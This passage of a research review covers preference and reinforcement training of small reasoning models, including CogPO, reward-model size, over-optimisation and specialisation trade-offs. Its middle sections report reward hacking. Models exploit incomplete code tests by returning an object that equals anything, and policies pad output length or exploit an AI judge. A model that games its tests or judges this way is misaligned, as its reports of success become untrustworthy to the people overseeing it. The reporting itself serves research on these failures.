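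The smaller of the two models was a base model, while the larger had already been trained to follow instructions, so the finding may reflect how much training a model has had rather than its size. The finding also comes from training with verifiable rewards, as do the results in *rSIM*, and dropping the penalty is riskier with a reward model.

### Solutions that a small model can follow

Developers can get around a weak policy's poor samples by training it on a stronger model's solutions. But a small model may be unable to follow them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Small Reasoning LLMs with Cognitive Preference Alignment*, adapted about 17,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 to suit smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter model did the work in three steps:

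1. It judged whether each solution was suitable for the small model, too brief for it to follow, or too complex.
2. It added missing steps to the brief solutions and simplified the complex ones.
3. It predicted whether the small model could reach the right answer from each rewritten solution. If not, it tried again, up to three times.

The researchers first trained the model with SFT on the suitable solutions and the successful rewrites. They then built preference pairs, using rewrites with errors as the incorrect solutions. Their training method, cognitive preference optimisation (CogPO), gives each kind of pair its own β.

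| Preferred solution | Rejected solution | β |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and suitable | Correct but too brief or too complex | 0.1 |
| Correct but too brief or too complex | Incorrect | 0.2 |
| Correct and suitable | Incorrect | 0.5 |

The loss is otherwise the same as in DPO:

loss = −log sigmoid(β of the pair · shift)

Here the shift is the DPO margin before multiplication by β.

The strength of each update is β · sigmoid(−β · shift). At the start, the shift is zero and the strength is 0.05 for β = 0.1 and 0.25 for β = 0.5. When the shift reaches 10, the strength has fallen to 0.027 for β = 0.1 and 0.003 for β = 0.5. The policy therefore learns to favour correct reasoning over incorrect reasoning more quickly with β = 0.5, but training keeps pushing the two apart for longer with β = 0.1.

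The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. DPO and CogPO used the same pairs, and both started from the model in the third row.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 73.6% | 89.5% | 33.3% |
| SFT on the original solutions | 20.0% | 80.0% | 92.3% | 37.4% |
| SFT on suitable and rewritten solutions | 26.7% | 84.0% | 91.9% | 38.4% |
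| The same SFT, then DPO | 23.3% | 83.4% | 92.6% | 40.0% |
| The same SFT, then CogPO | 30.0% | 84.4% | 93.3% | 40.9% |

CogPO did better than DPO on all four benchmarks, but by only two questions on AIME and five on MATH-500. The choice of SFT data mattered more. On MATH-500, training on the adapted solutions produced 20 more correct answers than training on the originals, while CogPO added two. A version without any rewriting reached 83.4%, so the rewriting contributed little.

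Cai and colleagues also tried using the 7-billion-parameter model itself to judge which solutions it could follow, but it was evidently worse at this than the 32-billion-parameter model. After SFT on the resulting data, accuracy was 13.3% on AIME and 80.2% on MATH-500, compared with 26.7% and 83.4% when the larger model was the judge.

The whole process improved a 14-billion-parameter comparison model more than a 3-billion-parameter one. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning remained too difficult for the smaller model even after rewriting. The comparison includes the SFT stage, so it does not show how much each model gained from the preference pairs.

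### Larger policies can also gain less

In other experiments, however, larger policies gained less. Hou, Du and colleagues (*Does RLHF Scale?*, 2024) trained policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters with the same 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average gain on reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. A 200-billion-parameter reward model produced the same trend, so the decline was not simply due to policies being larger than their reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a 6-billion-parameter policy also gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, because it performed better before optimisation.

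These results probably show one pattern at different model sizes. Very small policies may gain little because they rarely write anything worth reinforcing, and very large ones may because they already do most of what the reward favours. Hou and colleagues' smallest policy solved 48% of MATH problems before training, so it had plenty of good solutions to reinforce. Nobody in these studies trained models across the whole range of sizes with the same reward, which would test this explanation.

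### Policy size and over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the reward keeps rising but the quality of the outputs falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton provided the standard early measurements. They used a 6-billion-parameter gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained policies with PPO against the smaller reward models, without a KL penalty. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell along a curve:

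gold score = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √(KL divergence)

The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to the results. The curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gold score there is b · d.

When the 1.2- and 6-billion-parameter policies were trained against the same reward model, their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was almost the same for both. The larger policy therefore did not exploit the reward model more than the smaller one did. This result held for reward models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters, but two policies are too few to establish a trend.

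In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that model size strongly affects over-optimisation in DPO and two related methods. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with existing summaries. With the same values of β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference policy and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The larger models did much better, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO, which replaces the DPO loss with (margin − 1)². This loss is lowest at a margin of 1, so IPO stops widening the margin there, while the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

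The smaller models also relied more on length. DPO treats the change in an output's log-probability as a score, called the implicit reward. Output length explained much more of the variation in this reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity picks up the simplest feature that separates preferred outputs from rejected ones.

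This result is compatible with the earlier one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton changed the size of the policy and held the reward model fixed. In DPO the policy is the reward model, so a smaller policy also means a smaller reward model. The poor results at 1 billion parameters may therefore come from a less accurate reward model rather than from a policy that is unusually good at exploiting one. Neither study trained models to reason step by step.

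### Exploits that require a model of the evaluator

Small policies hacked much less in an experiment with programming tasks. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, used GRPO to train models to write code and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests. The tests had three planted weaknesses. One let a program pass every comparison with the correct answer by returning an object that evaluates as equal to anything. The researchers counted a solution as a hack if it passed at least 80% of these tests but less than 10% of the complete set.

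They also tested whether the models understood the weakness. They showed each model solutions that were known hacks and asked whether the code was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. The second column shows how often the model answered all three questions clearly. The 14-billion-parameter model is a larger model included for comparison.

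| Model size | Explained known hacks | Wrote hacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10% | 8% |
| 7 billion | 62% | 48% |
| 14 billion | 78% | 65% |

Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families had similar hacking rates, between 45% and 50%, so the jump after 1.5 billion is not specific to one family at that size. The further rise at 14 billion is less certain, because part of it may come from instruction tuning. Instruction-tuned models explained hacks more often than untuned ones, and the 7-billion-parameter figure of 62% matches the untuned Qwen model, while the tuned version reached 74%.

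In the 14-billion-parameter model, understanding developed before sustained hacking. Its ability to judge whether code was correct passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, its ability to predict what the tests would accept at step 47, and its ability to explain an exploit at step 103. Sustained hacking began at about step 164. When the researchers later repaired two of the three weaknesses, the model switched to the remaining one, which suggests that it had not just memorised a single trick.

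These rewards came from flawed tests rather than preferences, but the experiment helps to explain why findings about the effect of size differ. Policies can find some exploits by chance. Sampled responses always vary in length, so if longer ones score higher, training will lengthen the outputs even if the policy has no representation of the reward model. In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment, the word "absolutely" spread in the same way after appearing by chance in a few samples.

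Such exploits may be easier to learn than the task itself. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared training against an AI judge with training against an answer check. When the training data was cut to a fifth, the answer-check model did much worse on new problems than on its training problems, while the judge-trained model's reward carried over better. This is probably because a judge makes the same mistakes on many questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each question. A small model may therefore learn to exploit the judge even if it cannot learn the mathematics.

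Other exploits require the policy to understand how its outputs are evaluated. In code, for example, returning an object that equals everything helps only if the tests compare outputs in a particular way, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model is unlikely to write such an object by accident. If no sample contains the exploit, GRPO cannot reinforce it. Weak policies therefore miss complicated exploits for the same reason they miss good solutions. Small models can be more vulnerable to simple flaws in the reward, such as a preference for length, and less able to exploit complicated ones.

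Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, give more recent evidence from preference training. They trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, with the policies' own thinking switched off. A 4-billion-parameter judge model compared pairs of stories, and the policies were trained on its choices with online DPO. A separate 32-billion-parameter gold model, trained on Reddit votes, measured the quality of the stories. Each run lasted about 460 steps.

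When the judge reasoned before choosing, the two smallest policies reached their best gold ratings near the end of training. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one at around step 130, and both then declined. The largest policy still had the highest peak. Larger policies may find the judge's weaknesses sooner, or they may move away from their starting point in fewer steps. The second explanation would fit the finding that policies of different sizes peak at the same KL divergence.

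### A larger reward model for a small policy

Developers need the reward model only during training, so a large one does not make the finished small model more expensive to run. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on a 1.2-billion-parameter policy. Larger reward models led to higher gold scores. In the fitted curve, the coefficient a was nearly the same for all of them. The improvement therefore came from a smaller b, which means the gains fade more slowly.

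A reward model with a slightly lower b can let the policy train much further before quality declines. With invented values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.48 when the KL divergence is 55. If b is 0.18 instead, the score peaks at 1.86 when the KL divergence is 106, almost twice as high.

The most direct evidence for reasoning models comes from the Nemotron-Cascade study, in which Wang and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter reasoning policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest reward model encouraged longer outputs, and the policy trained with it scored much lower on Arena-Hard after an adjustment for style. This suggests that much of the apparent improvement came from length. The 72-billion-parameter reward model gave the best adjusted score and about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025, while programming results differed by less than 1%.

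Stabilising the training did not make up for the smaller reward model. With a KL penalty, training against it collapsed after about 350 steps. Wang and colleagues then averaged the loss within each output before averaging over the batch, which stopped long outputs from dominating. They also limited the reward to between −1 and 1.

| Training with the 7-billion-parameter reward model | Best step | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | AIME 2025 |
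|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6% |
| KL penalty, loss averaged within outputs | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2% |
| The same, with a limited reward | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2% |

The final change allowed 400 more training steps and raised the ordinary Arena-Hard score, but the adjusted score and AIME accuracy both fell slightly. The extra training seems to have improved the style of the answers more than their content.

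With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, an 8-billion-parameter policy needed none of these measures, scoring 75.0% on AIME 2025 without them and 73.8% with them. Whether a policy needs a KL penalty therefore depends on how reliable the reward is as well as how capable the policy is. A small policy that does well without the penalty when the reward comes from an answer check may still need it when the reward comes from a small reward model.

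Hou and colleagues found a smaller benefit. They trained a 9-billion-parameter policy with PPO, using reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters trained on both preferences and labels for correct answers. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks, which was 50.7% before PPO.

| Reward model | 4 responses per prompt | 16 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 52.3% | 53.0% |
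| 32 billion | 53.5% | 53.6% |

The larger reward model added 1.2 points with four responses per prompt but only 0.6 with 16, so extra samples partly made up for a weaker reward model. On MATH, its advantage shrank from 2.1 points to 0.5. The smaller reward model did better on AlignBench, a test of general conversation. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have learned more of the noise in the preference data.

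Raychev and colleagues also varied the size of the judge, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They measured quality with Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead normally means winning about 64% of comparisons. When judges gave a verdict without reasoning, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a higher peak with judges larger than itself. It peaked at 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. When judges reasoned first, however, the 8-billion-parameter judge led to a higher peak than the 14-billion-parameter one.

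Across all runs with non-reasoning judges, doubling the size of the policy was associated with a gain of 176 points, and doubling the size of the judge with a gain of 136. For reasoning judges, the gains were 119 and 116 points. The policy figures include the advantage that a larger model has before training, so they overstate the effect of policy size on the gain from feedback. The judge figures do not have this problem, because changing the judge leaves the starting policy the same. On this evidence, a developer who has to keep the policy small can still gain a good deal from a larger judge, at least for creative writing.

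Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a poor guide to which judge to use. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than non-reasoning judges at every size, yet they produced policies with lower peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. One 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge also trained a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%. However, the gold model may favour non-reasoning judges because, like them, it gives verdicts without reasoning. When a different and much larger model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of run, it preferred the non-reasoning judges' policies in only 42. A policy could also get high ratings from the gold model even when its stories lacked variety. In one run with a non-reasoning judge, 94% of the stories at the policy's highest-rated point began with the same line.

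## Specialised and general small models

A small model trained mainly on mathematics may beat a general model of the same size at mathematics but do worse at writing a letter. Developers can specialise a model at three stages. They can continue its pretraining (the initial training to predict text) on mathematical material, as Alibaba did to turn Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They can also use SFT on solutions from one domain, or reward good outputs only in that domain. Many specialised models have been through more than one of these stages, so it is often unclear which stage caused a gain or a loss.

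### The trade-off proposed in 2023

*Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning* (2023) argued that small models gain reasoning skill by giving up general ability. It hypothesised that a model with over 100 billion parameters can spread its capacity over many tasks, while a small one does better if training concentrates its limited capacity on one. The researchers used SFT to train FlanT5 models of 250 million to 11 billion parameters on solutions from GPT-3.5, which they estimated to have at least 175 billion parameters. Accuracy rose on GSM8K but fell on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied collection of difficult tasks.

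The models learned only by imitation and only from mathematics, so the loss could come from forgetting, in which training on one kind of text overwrites other skills, rather than from too little capacity for both mathematics and those skills. Training on a mixture of tasks can help distinguish these explanations. A model should be able to learn both if forgetting is the cause, but should gain less in mathematics from the mixture if capacity is the limit.

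### Mathematics models as chat models

Bhaskar and colleagues used a chat reward model to train their RLMT models to think before responding. They compared these models with others trained mainly for mathematics and similar reasoning. The table gives average scores across AlpacaEval, WildBench, Arena-Hard and a creative writing test.

| Model | Main training | Average |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Mathematical pretraining, then SFT on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 8.2 |
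| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 19.9 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (Qwen2.5-7B) | Answer checks on mathematics | 25.5 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | SFT on long reasoning solutions | 37.4 |
| OpenThinker2-7B with RLMT | The same, then the chat reward | 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with RLMT | SFT on chat, then the chat reward | 42.4 |

The first and last models are 34 points apart, but this gap doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation, because they had different starting points and only one had trained mainly on chat. SimpleRL-Zoo is more comparable to an RLMT run that also started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B without SFT. That run's four scores average 35.3 (the paper prints 30.2), about 10 points ahead of SimpleRL-Zoo. The base model averages about −5, so training on mathematics seems to have made it much better at chat, perhaps by teaching it to answer a request at all.

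A model trained with SFT on reasoning can be better at chat than a general one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before any training by Bhaskar and colleagues, averages 29.8 on the same tests, well below OpenThinker2-7B. But training OpenThinker2-7B with the chat reward raised its average by only 3 points, and it still scored below the model that had trained on chat throughout.

### Training on both

The mixed run of Llama-3.1-8B is a more direct test of the trade-off, because all the versions have the same starting model and number of updates. Bhaskar and colleagues alternated between batches of chat and mathematics, using mathematics problems that the model solved in 20% to 80% of its attempts. The table shows the versions that think before responding.

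| Training after the warm start | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 29.7% | −1.6 |
| Chat only | 19.4% | 52.3% | 38.1 |
| Half chat, half mathematics | 24.0% | 39.0% | 33.2 |
| Mathematics only | 24.7% | 28.5% | −1.8 |

Training on mathematics alone barely changed either chat score, so the model missed the chat gains it could have made but lost hardly any existing ability. The mixed run achieved 88% of the mathematics-only gain on MATH-500 and 88% of the chat-only gain on WildBench, with half the updates for each. This is evidence against a strict capacity limit, although the model solves only a quarter of the problems, which is far below the level at which such a limit might matter.

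On AlpacaEval, the mixed run kept only 41% of the gain. Having less chat data explains part of the loss, since a chat-only run with 4,000 prompts instead of about 7,500 reached 48.5%. The rest may come from including mathematics, or the 4,000-prompt run may have had more chat updates than the mixed one. Nemotron-Cascade avoids mixing the two signals by leaving mathematics requests out of its preference stage and training on them later with answer checks.

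A chat reward can also specialise a model too narrowly. When Bhaskar and colleagues switched to a newer and generally stronger reward model, the thinking model's average chat score rose from 11.5 after the warm start to 39.0, but its accuracy on the general-knowledge questions of MMLU-Redux fell from 61.1% to 47.7%. With their usual reward model, accuracy stayed at about 61%.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

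*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined over 20 open reasoning models. Those trained with reinforcement learning tended to carry their mathematical gains over to other tasks, while those trained with SFT often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. Because these models differed in many other ways, the researchers also ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger comparison model.

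Two versions were trained on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems, one through SFT on correct solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model and the other through GRPO with an answer check. The table shows averages over four benchmarks in each group.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| SFT | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
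| GRPO | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

The paper prints 60.0% for GRPO on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0%.

SFT changed the model much more than GRPO did. In a response to a request for a resignation email, the base model and the SFT model ranked 158 of the SFT model's output tokens differently, compared with 14 for the GRPO model. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are typical of long mathematical reasoning and of little use in an email.

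Some of the measured loss may come from answers that were not in the expected form. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise false statements, mostly through yes-or-no questions, so guessing should score about 50%. The SFT model scored 2.3%, which probably overstates how much worse it had become at recognising falsehoods.

Huan and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with preserving general ability, but the two versions of their model also learned from different texts. The SFT version imitated another model, while the GRPO version learned from its own solutions. SFT on the model's own correct solutions would show how much of the difference in general ability comes from the texts.

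Whether reinforcement learning preserves a model's other skills also depends on what it rewards. When the reward came from checking answers, GRPO left the model's IFEval score almost unchanged, moving it from 69.2% to 70.0%. With preference rewards, GRPO lowered IFEval scores by about 15 points in an RLMT model and about 20 in Nemotron-Cascade.

### Gains that come from the starting model

Some specialised models improve even when the reward carries no information. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues assigned rewards to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, the random rewards raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a contest held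 after the model's release.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping. Random rewards push each token's probability up about as often as down, so without clipping the pushes would roughly cancel. If clipping blocks further pushes once a probability has risen or fallen by 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 can have only its downward pushes blocked, because a 20% rise would take it above 1. Tokens that were already likely therefore become more likely. In Qwen2.5-Math, this would strengthen an existing tendency to reason in computer code, which usually helps it solve problems.

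Contamination, meaning that test problems appeared in the training data, is another possible cause. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this overlap, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen2.5-Math's technical report acknowledges possible contamination, because MATH's training and validation problems are so similar.

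Neither explanation is settled. Other researchers have argued that the bias from clipping is too small to teach a model anything, and have found gains from random rewards in stronger models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that the prompt also matters. It reports that random-reward training on strings of random tokens had sharply different results in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the strings. The paper proposes that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

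These experiments used reinforcement learning, but they are a reason for caution about preference studies that use only Qwen models, such as the work on hard negatives. If a Qwen model's MATH-500 accuracy rises after preference training, the model may have learned to reason better, or the training may have strengthened an existing habit or made the model more likely to recall a memorised solution.

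Comparing two kinds of preference data on the same model is safer than comparing a trained model with the untrained one, because a general benefit from any training would raise both results. Lu and colleagues found that hard negatives beat random pairs in all three of their Qwen models. A stricter control for DPO would swap the preferred and rejected solutions in a random half of the pairs. The labels would then contain no consistent signal, so any remaining gain would have to come from something other than the preferences.

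Testing a second model family and problems newer than the model would also help. Bhaskar and colleagues chose Llama for their follow-up experiments partly because of the odd results with Qwen. *Checking the Checkers* reports that attempts to prime models for reward hacking worked on Qwen models but not on the similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of family may affect findings on reward hacking too.

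### One arithmetic course for two models

*Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave the same preference training to Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The method, R3, used only 700 arithmetic problems, such as 92 × 79. When the small model gave a wrong or badly formatted answer, a much larger teacher model listed the errors and rewrote the solution. If the rewrite was correct, R3 used it as the preferred output and the small model's failed attempt as the rejected one. R3 combined DPO on these pairs with SFT on correct solutions.

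The table shows results with Amazon's Nova Premier as the teacher. The letters task is to join the last letters of several words.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Letters | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, before R3 | 83.1% | 62.4% | 40.7% | 70.8% |
| General, after R3 | 88.3% | 63.6% | 53.3% | 71.8% |
| Mathematics, before R3 | 48.6% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mathematics, after R3 | 90.1% | 71.6% | 32.7% | 54.6% |

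The mathematics model's large gains are mostly an artefact of answer formatting. Before training, it often left out the tags the test required, and the researchers attribute its low scores to this. Two other mathematics models, built on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, also improved on commonsense questions, from 15.2% to 42.4% and from 45.6% to 52.1% respectively. Arithmetic problems don't teach common sense, so these models probably just learned to format their answers correctly.

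After R3, the mathematics model was 8 points ahead of the general model on MATH-500 but 17 behind on commonsense questions and 21 behind on letters. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned versions of the two models show the same pattern, with the mathematics version 5 points ahead on MATH-500 and 35 behind on commonsense questions. These results are better evidence of a trade-off than the chat comparison. They also suggest that the trade-off comes from pretraining, since the gap remained after two different kinds of later training.

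How much the preference pairs contributed is less clear. For the mathematics model, SFT on the teacher's own solutions to the 700 problems gave 90.5% on GSM8K and 58.6% on MATH-500. R3 reached 70.4% on MATH-500 without DPO and 71.6% with it. Most of R3's advantage on that benchmark therefore came from training on corrected solutions, not from comparing them with the failed ones.

The general model's improvement outside mathematics depended on the teacher. With DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, the model's scores on letters and commonsense questions did not change. When the researchers also replaced the arithmetic with 350 logic problems, GSM8K accuracy rose 2.5 points to 85.6%, while MATH-500 accuracy stayed at about 62%.

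Repeated rewriting improved the training data. The researchers read the preferred solutions for 164 cases and found flawed or inconsistent reasoning in 23 of the first correct versions, compared with 8 of the final versions. They did not report a similar count for solutions written by the finished model.

### Financial questions

In *Efficient Post-Training for Industry-Specialized Reasoning in Small Language Models*, Cai, Liu and colleagues specialised Qwen3-4B for FinQA, a set of questions about company reports. In one example, an airline spent $9,896 million on fuel, which was 23.6% of its operating expenses. To find the total operating expenses, a model has to pick out both figures and divide, which gives about $41,932 million.

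SFT on correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy from 71.1% to 75.0%, but SFT on correct solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered it to 60.2%. A correct answer was therefore not enough to make a solution good training data. The researchers then applied DPO to the more accurate model, using pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, which an AI judge had labelled by comparing each with the known answer.

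| Source of the pairs | Accuracy after DPO |
|---|---|
| Correct solution from DeepSeek-R1, wrong one from the 1.5-billion-parameter model | 69.7% |
| Both solutions from the same one of those two models | 75.1% |
| The same, but only for the hardest quarter of the questions | 75.5% |
| Both solutions from the model in training | 78.6% |

In the worst set, DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the correct solutions and none of the wrong ones, so DPO could simply favour its style. In the best set, both solutions were in the style of the model being trained, and the wrong ones contained that model's own mistakes. Both also used reasoning that the model could follow. CogPO rewrites a larger model's solutions to try to achieve this.

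The final model outscored DeepSeek-R1, which reached 71.8%. However, an AI judge both labelled the preference pairs and graded the test answers, so part of the gain could come from answers that such a judge accepts too easily. The researchers tested only on FinQA, so the experiment cannot show whether the model lost any general ability.

### Reasoning with cited table cells

In finance, a reader may also need to see which figures support each step. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *RSAT*, trained six small models to answer questions about tables and cite the cells behind every step. SFT on about 900 examples taught the format. GRPO then used a reward calculated from several scores, with no preference pairs:

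reward = answer + 0.3 · valid citations + 0.5 · support + 0.2 · brevity

The answer score measures word overlap with the known answer, and the citation score is the share of cited cells that exist. The support score is an entailment model's estimate of the probability that the cited cells imply the step. The brevity score falls when a step cites more than three cells. An output in the wrong format loses a point.

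The paper calls the support score faithfulness, in the same sense as the FaithRL study. The table shows how it changed.

| Parameters | Qwen2.5, SFT | Qwen2.5, GRPO | Llama 3, SFT | Llama 3, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion (Qwen), 1 billion (Llama) | 0.149 | 0.847 | 0.192 | 0.480 |
| 3 billion | 0.213 | 0.946 | 0.269 | 0.735 |
| 7 billion (Qwen), 8 billion (Llama) | 0.234 | 0.977 | 0.288 | 0.972 |

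Llama was slightly ahead at every size after SFT, so the Qwen models' lead appeared only during GRPO. The smallest Qwen model has 50% more parameters than the smallest Llama, which may explain part of the gap between them. But the 3-billion-parameter models also differed by 0.21, even though both had answer scores of 0.592. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the two families were similar, both close to the maximum of 1. An experiment on only one family could therefore give a misleading idea of how large a model has to be for this kind of training.

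The models learned to cite relevant cells only when the reward required it. Without the support term, the largest Qwen model's support score fell from 0.977 to 0.117, while its answer score rose slightly, from 0.619 to 0.635. The same entailment model supplied both the reward and the final measurement, so the policies may have learned to score well with that model in particular. Outputs also became much shorter, and some models wrote only a single step per answer. A step that just repeats one cell is easy to support, so a high score does not always mean that the model has explained how it reached its answer.
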